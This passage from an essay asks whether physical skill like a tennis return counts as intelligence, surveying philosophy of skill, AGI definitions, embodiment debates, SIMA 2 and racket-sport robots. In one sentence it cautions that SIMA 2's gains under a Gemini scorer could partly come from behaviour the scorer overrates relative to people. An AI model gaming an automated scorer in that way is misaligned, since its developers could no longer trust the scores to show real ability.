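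On Stanley and Williamson's account, a person who is skilled at returning serve is disposed to have the knowledge needed to guide each return. This is knowledge of facts that she could express only by pointing, such as that the racket should go *there*, *now*. A general rule would not be enough, because she would still have to apply it to this particular ball in time. They think this also explains how experts cope with new situations, since the same disposition produces different knowledge for each serve. It also explains how a very good player can lose on purpose without anyone noticing, because she can use what she knows to miss convincingly.

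The account is least convincing about control. Suppose two players both know where the racket should be, but one regularly gets it there and the other is three centimetres out. The second player seems less skilled, although she knows the same thing. Stanley and Williamson suggest that motor ability is plausibly also a disposition to know, so they could say that she doesn't know how to move her arm. But then it is hard to think of any lack of skill they couldn't redescribe as a lack of knowledge.

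Other philosophers have attacked the two authors' original 2001 version of the theory. Noë replied that they had given no reason to take it seriously, and *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) calls it highly contested. One apparent counterexample is Henry M., who could not retain new facts after brain surgery but could still learn new skills. But Stanley has since used evidence from people with memory disorders to argue that knowledge of facts is essential to skill.

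Ryle would probably have objected to dividing the return into parts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagines a foreigner at a cricket match who has seen the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and asks which of them is in charge of team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, and "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks". Similarly, someone who looks for the intelligence in a return as a separate event, before or alongside the stroke, may be looking for the wrong kind of thing.

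Premise (B) doesn't depend on which side is right. Ryle thinks a skilled return is intelligent in its own right, while Stanley and Williamson think it is intelligent because knowledge guides it. Both sides use "intelligent" broadly. One of Stanley's examples is a dog called Pip, who knows when to leap for a Frisbee. Pip's timing may be intelligent in this sense, but nobody would infer from it that Pip can handle many kinds of task.

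### Bodily intelligence and the g factor

In his theory of multiple intelligences, the psychologist Howard Gardner counts bodily ability as an intelligence of its own, alongside others such as linguistic and logical intelligence. A tennis champion would then be highly intelligent, but in a different way from a mathematician.

Psychologists who study test scores usually complain that Gardner has renamed talents as intelligences. Tests of bodily skill generally have a positive but weak correlation with g, the general factor in people's scores on mental tests, so a person's coordination is a poor guide to their reasoning. Vocabulary and reasoning tests correlate with g more strongly.

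That is a good reason not to use a tennis match as an IQ test, but it doesn't settle whether tennis takes intelligence. An ability that almost everyone has will hardly affect a correlation among people, however much computation it takes. For example, nearly all adults can judge roughly where a slowly thrown ball will land, so this ability can't explain much of the difference between their scores. Laboratory tests of motor skill, such as keeping a pointer on a moving dot, also have no opponent, so they leave out most of the work of reading the other player and choosing shots.

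Gardner's defenders have a harder time arguing that a machine without bodily skill lacks *general* intelligence. A weaker correlation between bodily skill and other abilities supports treating it as separate, but also undermines that argument.

### Definitions that leave the body out

Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AI systems on ten mental abilities, leave out motor skill and the sense of touch because they want to measure what a mind can do, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors" (actuators are parts that produce movement, such as motors or muscles). Their definition explicitly excludes Gardner's bodily ability. They do include physical work in their definition of "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

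Hendrycks and colleagues have a sensible reason for excluding physical skill, since a machine shouldn't lose points for a weak motor. But their list doesn't separate physical from mental skills very clearly. Under "speed", it gives two points out of 100 for reaction times and one for moving a pointer quickly and accurately, for example by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 earned none of these three points. Under "visual processing", the list includes a question about the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. So they count some of what a tennis player does, including fast reactions and judgments about movement, but exclude the stroke.

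Chen and colleagues think that today's language models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they say that objecting to a model's lack of a body is an "anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would credit intelligence to an alien we knew only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. Johnson reports the related point that people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, and we don't hold this against human intelligence.

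Two readers of Daily Nous objected to this argument. Daniel Story notes that the article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio lacks something by the article's own standard, and saying so can't be a bias. Chen and colleagues could point to the word "almost", but they would then have to explain why movement is one of the tasks that a system need not be able to do.

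Will Conner objects that bodies matter because they give a creature feedback it has to adapt to. He also complains that the article treats Hawking as a brain in a vat, when Hawking had a body all his life. Hawking grew up walking, writing and handling things before his illness. His case is good evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but it isn't evidence that intelligence could develop without movement. The same limit applies to the case of S.A., who could reason after losing language but had used it for most of his life.

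*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma, 2026) offers a way to answer Conner's point without requiring a body. Ma defines intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. Ma argues that it requires "grounding", some way of tying symbols to meanings that hold up outside the system, and that either a body or a digital environment can provide this, as long as the system senses the digital environment and acts on it in a continuous loop. A computer game seems to qualify, since a player who is wrong about what a key does will soon make a failed move.

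### Arguments that a machine needs a body

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) take the opposite view in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They reject the objection that walking, grasping and avoiding obstacles belong to robotics, and that general intelligence is only about learning, planning and reasoning. The same argument, they say, would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning, and early AI research showed how badly such abstractions oversimplify. Even planning a route depends on physical details, such as whether the ceiling is high enough for the robot and whether the floor will bear its weight.

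This is a strong argument that planning must take bodies into account, but a weaker one that the planner must have a body. An architect in a wheelchair, for example, can work out whether a lorry will fit under a bridge.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that there is no agreed test for AGI, so in practice a system has it when enough experts are convinced. Superhuman chess did not convince people, nor did passing exams in many subjects. Written tests of common sense might convince some. Tan and Jaiswal conclude that most careful researchers will not be convinced until a robot has coped with live, uncontrolled situations over a long period.

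As a prediction about researchers, this argument has partly failed, because Chen and colleagues said in 2026 that they were convinced, even though no robot was involved. It also relies on elimination, but the failure of earlier tests to convince people doesn't show that a physical test is required. A long and varied software test might be enough. Tan and Jaiswal's own definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, though they also say that no game or simulation is as unpredictable as the real world.

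Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins reach a similar position from robotics in their book chapter *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*. Turing had suggested asking a machine for a sonnet. ChatGPT writes one on demand, as Brown University's summary of the chapter points out, but Tellex and Watkins don't accept this as proof of intelligence. On Brown University's Substack page, they call robotics the grand challenge of AI. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports on a team of neuroscientists that wants the next generation of AI to have a sense of embodiment, so that it reasons better and is safer.

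Tellex and Watkins could be right that conversation is not a sufficient test of intelligence even if a body is unnecessary. A wordless puzzle game, for example, requires neither conversation nor a body.

### Four cases

The positions are easier to compare on people and machines who have some parts of the skill and not others.

| Case | Reads and predicts in time | Chooses good shots | Makes the stroke |
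|---|---|---|---|
| A champion who becomes paralysed | yes | yes | no |
| A coach who cannot play | perhaps not | yes | no |
| A champion who cannot read | yes | yes | yes |
| A model that picks good shots but has no arm | depends on its speed | yes | no |

The paralysed champion can still watch a film of a serve and know at once where the ball is going. Stanley and Williamson can say that she keeps most of what made her skilled. Some philosophers would add that she still knows how to play because she could play in normal circumstances, just as a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play the piano. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, she would lose little more than the point for moving a pointer. Her case is a bigger problem for Gardner's theory. Either she lost an intelligence when she lost the use of her limbs, which sounds wrong, or bodily intelligence is largely something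 other than moving the body.

The coach knows a lot about tennis and can put much of it into sentences, such as "he serves wide when he is behind". But he may need three seconds to see what the champion sees in a fifth of a second. Stanley and Williamson would say that he has general knowledge but lacks the disposition to produce the right knowledge for this ball at this moment. Neither he nor the paralysed champion can use an arm to play, so the difference between them is the speed and precision of their knowledge. That difference looks mental, and turn-based games with unlimited thinking time do not measure it.

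The champion who cannot read is the best example for the objection. Her skill does not depend on her own reading, but she does talk to her coach, so her case is not evidence about thinking without language. Her case also shows a weakness in tests built around text, which would underrate her intelligence. She could score at most 88 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because reading and writing are worth ten points together and the speed of each is worth one more. She would even miss part of Chen and colleagues' lowest tier of evidence, which includes basic literacy. Chen and colleagues would not call her unintelligent, since they treat people as the clearest examples of general intelligence and the tiers as evidence, not requirements.

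The model without an arm resembles the coach if it takes ten seconds to answer and the paralysed champion if it answers before the ball arrives. Chen and colleagues would give it credit either way, and Tan and Jaiswal would want to see it run a robot. But using a robot would bring back the problem of the harness. Anthropic tested language models as robot controllers and found that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model. The same model can do well when it writes a control program but poorly when it sets the force of each motor directly. So if the robot missed the ball, the tester would not know whether the cause was the model's judgment or the robot's arm.

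This model also differs from a person who plays chess by dictating moves. That person is playing chess in full, because it makes no difference to the game who moves the pieces. In tennis, making the shot is part of the game, so the model could be an excellent judge of tennis without playing it.

### Tennis as a game that people made

Tennis is also a problem for some defenders of game tests. Ying and colleagues defend these tests by arguing that human games together cover nearly every human skill. People invented tennis and millions enjoy it, so by that argument it belongs in the sample as much as Sokoban does, and so do football, juggling and hide-and-seek.

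Ying and colleagues could exclude games like tennis for the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give, that such games measure actuators and sensors. But then the collection would no longer cover everything people play, and they would have to narrow their claim that it represents human ability. Or they could include tennis in principle and admit that their 100 digital games sample only one part of the range. They have in effect done this already by describing their sample as limited.

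A tennis video game would restore only some of what is missing. It keeps the opponent, the flight of the ball and the choice of shot, but replaces the stroke with a key press. Ying and colleagues' harness also has the model choose its key presses a full second at a time. In a realistic simulation, a serve could leave the racket and pass the receiver within that second, so the model would have to commit to its moves before seeing the ball in flight. The score would then depend heavily on guessing and hardly at all on tracking the ball.

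### What each position means for the objection

For Hendrycks and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, tennis supports premise (B) only to the extent that it requires judgment. Judgment can be tested on a screen, with films of serves or with fast games, so on their view tennis gives no reason to stop testing language models, though it may at most be a reason to add timed tests.

If Ryle, Gardner, or Stanley and Williamson are right, the stroke is part of the intelligence too, and premise (B) is true of the whole return. Puzzle games then leave out a real kind of intelligence, so a perfect score on them can't establish that a machine has all the intelligence people have. The score is still evidence about the abilities the games require, just as a mathematics exam is evidence about mathematical ability even though it doesn't test music.

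Tan and Jaiswal and the Brown roboticists would discount high scores the most, because no result on a screen would persuade them that a machine is generally intelligent. But even on their view, low scores on new games can show that a language model falls short, because a model that can't work out what a key does in a simple grid, with no time limit, is unlikely to do better when the world is moving. This supports the first reading of the objection, that language models are poor candidates, but not the second, that testing them reveals little.

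## Whether models trained on text can acquire physical skills

Premise (C) of the objection is that a model trained on text cannot acquire what text does not convey. A tennis stroke is a good test of this premise. People have written a great deal about tennis, but a reader who has never held a racket can't return a serve. A language model might still learn to play, because developers can train it on more than text.

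### What text leaves out of a stroke

A coach may tell a pupil to brush up the back of the ball without saying how fast to swing or how far to tilt the racket, and probably couldn't say. Skilled players can get the movement right without being able to put it fully into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. A model trained on every coaching manual would learn the phrase about brushing the ball, but not the numbers that a robot's motors need.

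Recordings of movement also miss some of this knowledge, which a robot can gain through practice. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, taught tennis to a humanoid robot using five hours of recorded movements by five amateurs. Their cameras could not capture the wrist precisely during a swing, so they let the robot find its own wrist movements by trial and error in a simulation. It landed 96.5% of its simulated forehands near the target, compared with 82.4% when it had to copy the recorded wrist movements.

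A stroke also needs constant correction. The ball arrives at 15 to 30 metres per second and touches the racket for a few milliseconds. *TaskNPoint* (Werner, Demler and colleagues, 2026) notes that only about 20 centimetres of the racket's path, around contact, determines where the ball goes. Elite table tennis players take roughly 230 milliseconds to react, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, and a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 4.6 metres in that time. A player therefore has to act on a prediction and keep adjusting it. No written plan can contain those adjustments, because they depend on each incoming ball.

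Text contains some of the information needed to learn a physical skill. Textbooks give equations for gravity, air resistance and bouncing, and engineers use them to build simulations in which robots practise. A language model that can write programs might in principle write both the simulation and the program that trains the robot, and so produce a way of hitting a ball that no text describes.

The equations still have to be adapted to real balls. Zhang and colleagues randomly varied the simulated ball's weight, bounce and air resistance so that the robot could handle the real values. The real robot returned 91% of forehands into the court, compared with 17% when trained without this variation. Premise (C) is right that reading is not enough to learn a stroke, but it is less convincing if "acquire" includes what a model could learn by arranging practice.

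### What models know about space and movement

Researchers can use a method called probing to look for physical knowledge in a model trained only on text. For example, they might give the model the names of thousands of cities and record the numbers its network computes for each name. They then train a very simple second program to work out each city's latitude and longitude from those numbers. If the program also succeeds on cities left out of its training, the model's internal numbers contain a rough map, learned from text alone. Researchers can also use probing to look for knowledge of colours or falling objects.

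Such a success would count against the broadest version of premise (C), since the model would have learned something about space from text that few sentences state outright. It would not show that the model could use the information to act. Physical skills can also require more precision, because a racket that is 20 centimetres off misses the ball, while placing a city to within 50 kilometres is enough to show a fair knowledge of geography.

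Vision-language models can learn about space more directly, from images. *Perceiving and Predicting Dynamic Sports* (Braicu, DelPreto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such models can tell about a tennis ball from the player's point of view. An expert wore a head-mounted camera for 85 rallies, while fixed cameras around the court recorded the ball's actual position. The researchers attached small prediction networks to 13 versions of existing vision models, some of which had a language component, and trained them on part of the footage.

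Every version could use two images a tenth of a second apart to predict whether the player's next stroke would be a forehand or a backhand, and was right at least 98% of the time. Predictions of when the player would hit the ball were off by about 0.14 seconds on average, and most predictions of where the player would hit it were off by about a metre. A racket's head is about 25 centimetres wide, so a player who relied on one such prediction would usually miss. The models located the ball better as it approached, which would give a robot a chance to correct its swing.

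Braicu and colleagues also compared vision-language models with and without their language component. Including it slightly improved the three larger models, but models built only for images did about as well overall, so most of the useful information seems to have come from vision.

The main difficulty was judging distance. In a separate test with one image model, adding depth information cut the error in the ball's position by 50% to 60%. Showing models a longer series of images did not help them predict the ball's path, which suggests that they relied partly on the rest of the scene. The footage came from one player in one session, so those cues might not work on another court.

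### How a language model learns to output movements

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that developers have trained further to control a robot or a character in a game. SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describe one from Google DeepMind that plays 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse. Developers can build a robot controller in much the same way:

1. They start with a model that already handles images and words. For SIMA 2, this was a small version of Google's Gemini.
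2. They collect demonstrations, each with an instruction, a series of images and a record of what a person did at each moment.
3. They write the actions in a form that the model can output. SIMA 2 produces text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses and mouse movements. For a robot arm, the output might be "right 3, down 1, grip open".
4. They train the model to predict the person's next action from the images and the instruction, much as it earlier learned to predict the next word.
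5. They run the model in a loop. It receives an image, outputs a short series of actions, and receives a new image that shows the result.

The developers of SIMA 2 then added reinforcement learning.

The SIMA Team writes that starting from a model trained on internet data helps such systems deal with objects and scenes that their action training did not include. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 went to the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its action training was in English. In these cases, the earlier training helped SIMA 2 understand what to do, but it learned how to move from demonstrations.

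Fast movement is harder for these models. *Intercepting the Future* says that they ["remain confined to scenes where the world holds still"]. 

A model that needs a fifth of a second to turn an image into a movement reaches for where a moving object was. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) adds a second network that predicts where moving objects will soon be and passes this prediction to the original model, much as people anticipate to make up for slow reactions. The *DynamicVLA* (2026) tests include grasping a rolling tennis ball and picking out the slower of two moving balls. These tasks require a robot to connect words with motion, but a rolling ball gives it far more time to react than a serve would.

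### What Gemini could do before and after training on actions

SIMA Team also tested ordinary Gemini models, which had not been trained on actions, in the ten virtual worlds used to train SIMA 2. The small model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though the researchers worked hard on the instructions and the output format. They conclude that current training on language and images does not produce skilled interaction, which developers have to train explicitly.

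This result supports part of premise (C) but changes the explanation. Gemini had learned from images, audio and video as well as text, so a lack of pictures can't explain its failure. It lacked experience of acting and seeing what happened next. The result also dates from 2025, and later language models became much better at turn-based games without this kind of movement training, so newer models might do better.

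After training on actions, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to the success rate of people who knew the games. The improvement can't be attributed to Gemini alone, because the developers also changed the training data and added reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 remained weaker at combat. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for instance, a player must creep up from downwind, strike quickly, and make split-second decisions if the deer runs.

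The researchers then tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, both of which they had kept out of its action training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas SIMA 1 had completed tasks in only two. Video game players who had never played either game succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a selection of the ASKA tasks and 19% of a selection of the Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these beginners.

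That comparison provides little evidence about speed of learning. It included only first attempts, because people stopped being beginners within two or three tasks. ASKA is a better test than Minecraft, which was far from new to Gemini because so much has been written about it online.

SIMA 2 can also improve in an unfamiliar game without new human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. The developers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, its scores rose over several rounds to near human scores, and above them in some cases. The developers had checked the scoring against human preferences on only a small set of attempts, so part of the gain could come from behavior that Gemini scores higher than people would.

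Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that Julian Togelius and his colleagues want an AI to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, learning about as fast as people do. They say researchers are "nowhere near solving" this challenge. SIMA 2's results don't contradict them, because following short instructions in two games is much easier than winning a hundred.

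Learning to act also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. It scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model in programming, 15% lower in competition mathematics and 20% lower in advanced science. SIMA Team describe the losses as modest, but such losses matter to anyone who wants one system to do everything.

### Robots that play racket sports

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that some tasks people consider difficult, such as chess, are easier for machines than tasks people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room. SIMA Team apply this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, to today's models, which can summarise a legal document more easily than they can clear a dinner table. Racket sports don't fit neatly into this contrast, because they are physical and people find them difficult too.

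Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, an arm mounted on rails, played at an amateur level. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost to all the most advanced players. It had 17 small networks for different skills, such as returning a serve with topspin, and a separate controller chose one each time the opponent hit the ball.

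Sony's robot Ace has since performed much better. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against players with more than ten years of experience, as heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports, but it could not yet outplay professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists its matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace beat seven of them at least once, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world ranking, and the Olympic medallist Miu Hirano. Only four of the eight played before outside umpires, and Ace beat each of those four at least once, though it lost two of three matches against one of them. Hirano thought Ace could rank among the top ten women and around 50th among men.

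Part of Ace's success comes from its hardware. It responds to what it sees in 20.2 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time a human takes. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, explain that they built the arm themselves because no commercial robot was fast enough. A win over a professional therefore doesn't by itself show that Ace reads the game better.

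Tennis robots are less advanced, partly because a humanoid has to run and keep its balance as well as swing. *ATHLETE* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined general recordings of people moving with strokes from a ten-minute video of one player practising. Werner and colleagues needed only one video of each stroke.

| Robot | Sport | Human examples used | Result with real balls |
|---|---|---|---|
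| D'Ambrosio and colleagues | table tennis | balls recorded in play | won 13 of 29 matches |
| Ace (Sony AI) | table tennis | shots from earlier matches | beat seven of eight professionals at least once |
| Zhang and colleagues | tennis | five hours of movements | returned 91% of forehands and 78% of backhands into court |
| Tian and colleagues | tennis | general movements and a ten-minute video | hit 90% of forehands and 87% of backhands |
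| Werner and colleagues | tennis | one video per stroke | hit balls thrown by a person |

The tennis percentages are not comparable, because Zhang and colleagues counted balls that landed in court while Tian and colleagues counted hits. Zhang and colleagues' figures also come from only 20 trials. Both robots located the ball with motion-capture cameras around the court, so they did not have to judge its position from the player's own view, which the vision models in the study by Braicu and colleagues had difficulty doing.

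Other robots have copied more of what people do. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) presents a humanoid that learned the strokes of Nadal, Federer and Djokovic from television broadcasts and can serve without motion capture. The robot in *Humanoid Badminton* (2026) jumps as it returns shots in rallies with people.

None of the five robots in the table uses a language model to move its racket. They learned their strokes mainly by practising in simulation, using networks far smaller than language models. The network that chooses Ace's movements during rallies has about 4.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model.

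In *SAS-Prompt* (Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues, 2025), a language model acted somewhat like a coach for a table tennis robot. An existing controller could already hit the ball by sending a speed to each of the robot's eight motors. The language model read a written record of earlier shots and proposed a multiplier for each motor's speed, such as 1.1 to make it run 10% faster. The robot tried the new speeds, and the researchers added the result to the record for the next attempt. The model could work towards a goal stated in words, such as landing the ball near the far edge of the table, but it did not control the arm during the stroke.

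Moravec's paradox has therefore mostly changed rather than disappeared. Engineers may have found it easier to build a robot that plays professional table tennis than one that clears a table, because the ball, the table and the rules are always the same, so they can simulate them and let the robot practise as long as necessary. Dinner tables differ from house to house, and nobody can prepare a robot for every combination of plates, leftovers and people moving around the table.

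### How fast a general system could learn tennis

Peter Stone, the chief scientist at Sony AI, compares the table tennis robot Ace with the chess computer Deep Blue because both were breakthroughs. Both are also limited to one game, so Ace's victories do not show that machines have the general intelligence people use to take up a new sport.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained each of their basic networks for about 2.4 billion steps of simulation. If each step stood for one of the 50 commands that the robot receives per second, that would be more than 13,000 hours of table tennis. Someone who played for five hours a week would need about 50 years to play that much. After this training, the robot still played only at an amateur level.

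Werner and colleagues' method comes closer to how people learn. It trained a humanoid robot to hit forehands and backhands, kick footballs and pick up boxes, in under an hour on a single graphics processor. An hour of computing can contain far more than an hour of practice, though, because simulations can run many copies of a robot at once. People also chose the skills, demonstrated each one, marked its key moment and set the goal, and the programmers wrote the rule for choosing a stroke. The robot only had to hit the ball well, not aim it at a spot in the opponent's court. The same method can teach a second sport, but the robot can't yet learn one without this help.

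A fairer test of the objection would start with a general vision-language-action model that can already control a humanoid body but has never practised a racket sport. Like an adult beginner, it would get demonstrations, spoken advice and a limited number of hours on court. Its developers would not be allowed to build a tennis simulation for it. Testers would compare the number of hours it needed to learn to return most gentle serves with the number people need. They could then move it to badminton, where the shuttlecock slows sharply in flight, and see whether it learned the second sport faster than the first.

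The same test could show whether language helps. Testers would give one copy of the model demonstrations and advice, and another copy only demonstrations. If advice such as "hit the ball further in front of you" made the first copy learn faster over repeated trials, training on text would have contributed to a physical skill, even though text alone could not teach the whole stroke.

Until someone runs such a test, how well the objection applies depends on how a model was trained. It holds for a model trained only on text, because that training never involves correcting a movement. It also largely holds for vision-language models that weren't trained on actions, judging by Gemini's results in 2025. But "cannot" is too strong for models trained to act, since SIMA 2 transferred some of its skill to games outside that training. Whether such a model could learn to return a serve nearly as quickly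 as a person does is still unknown.
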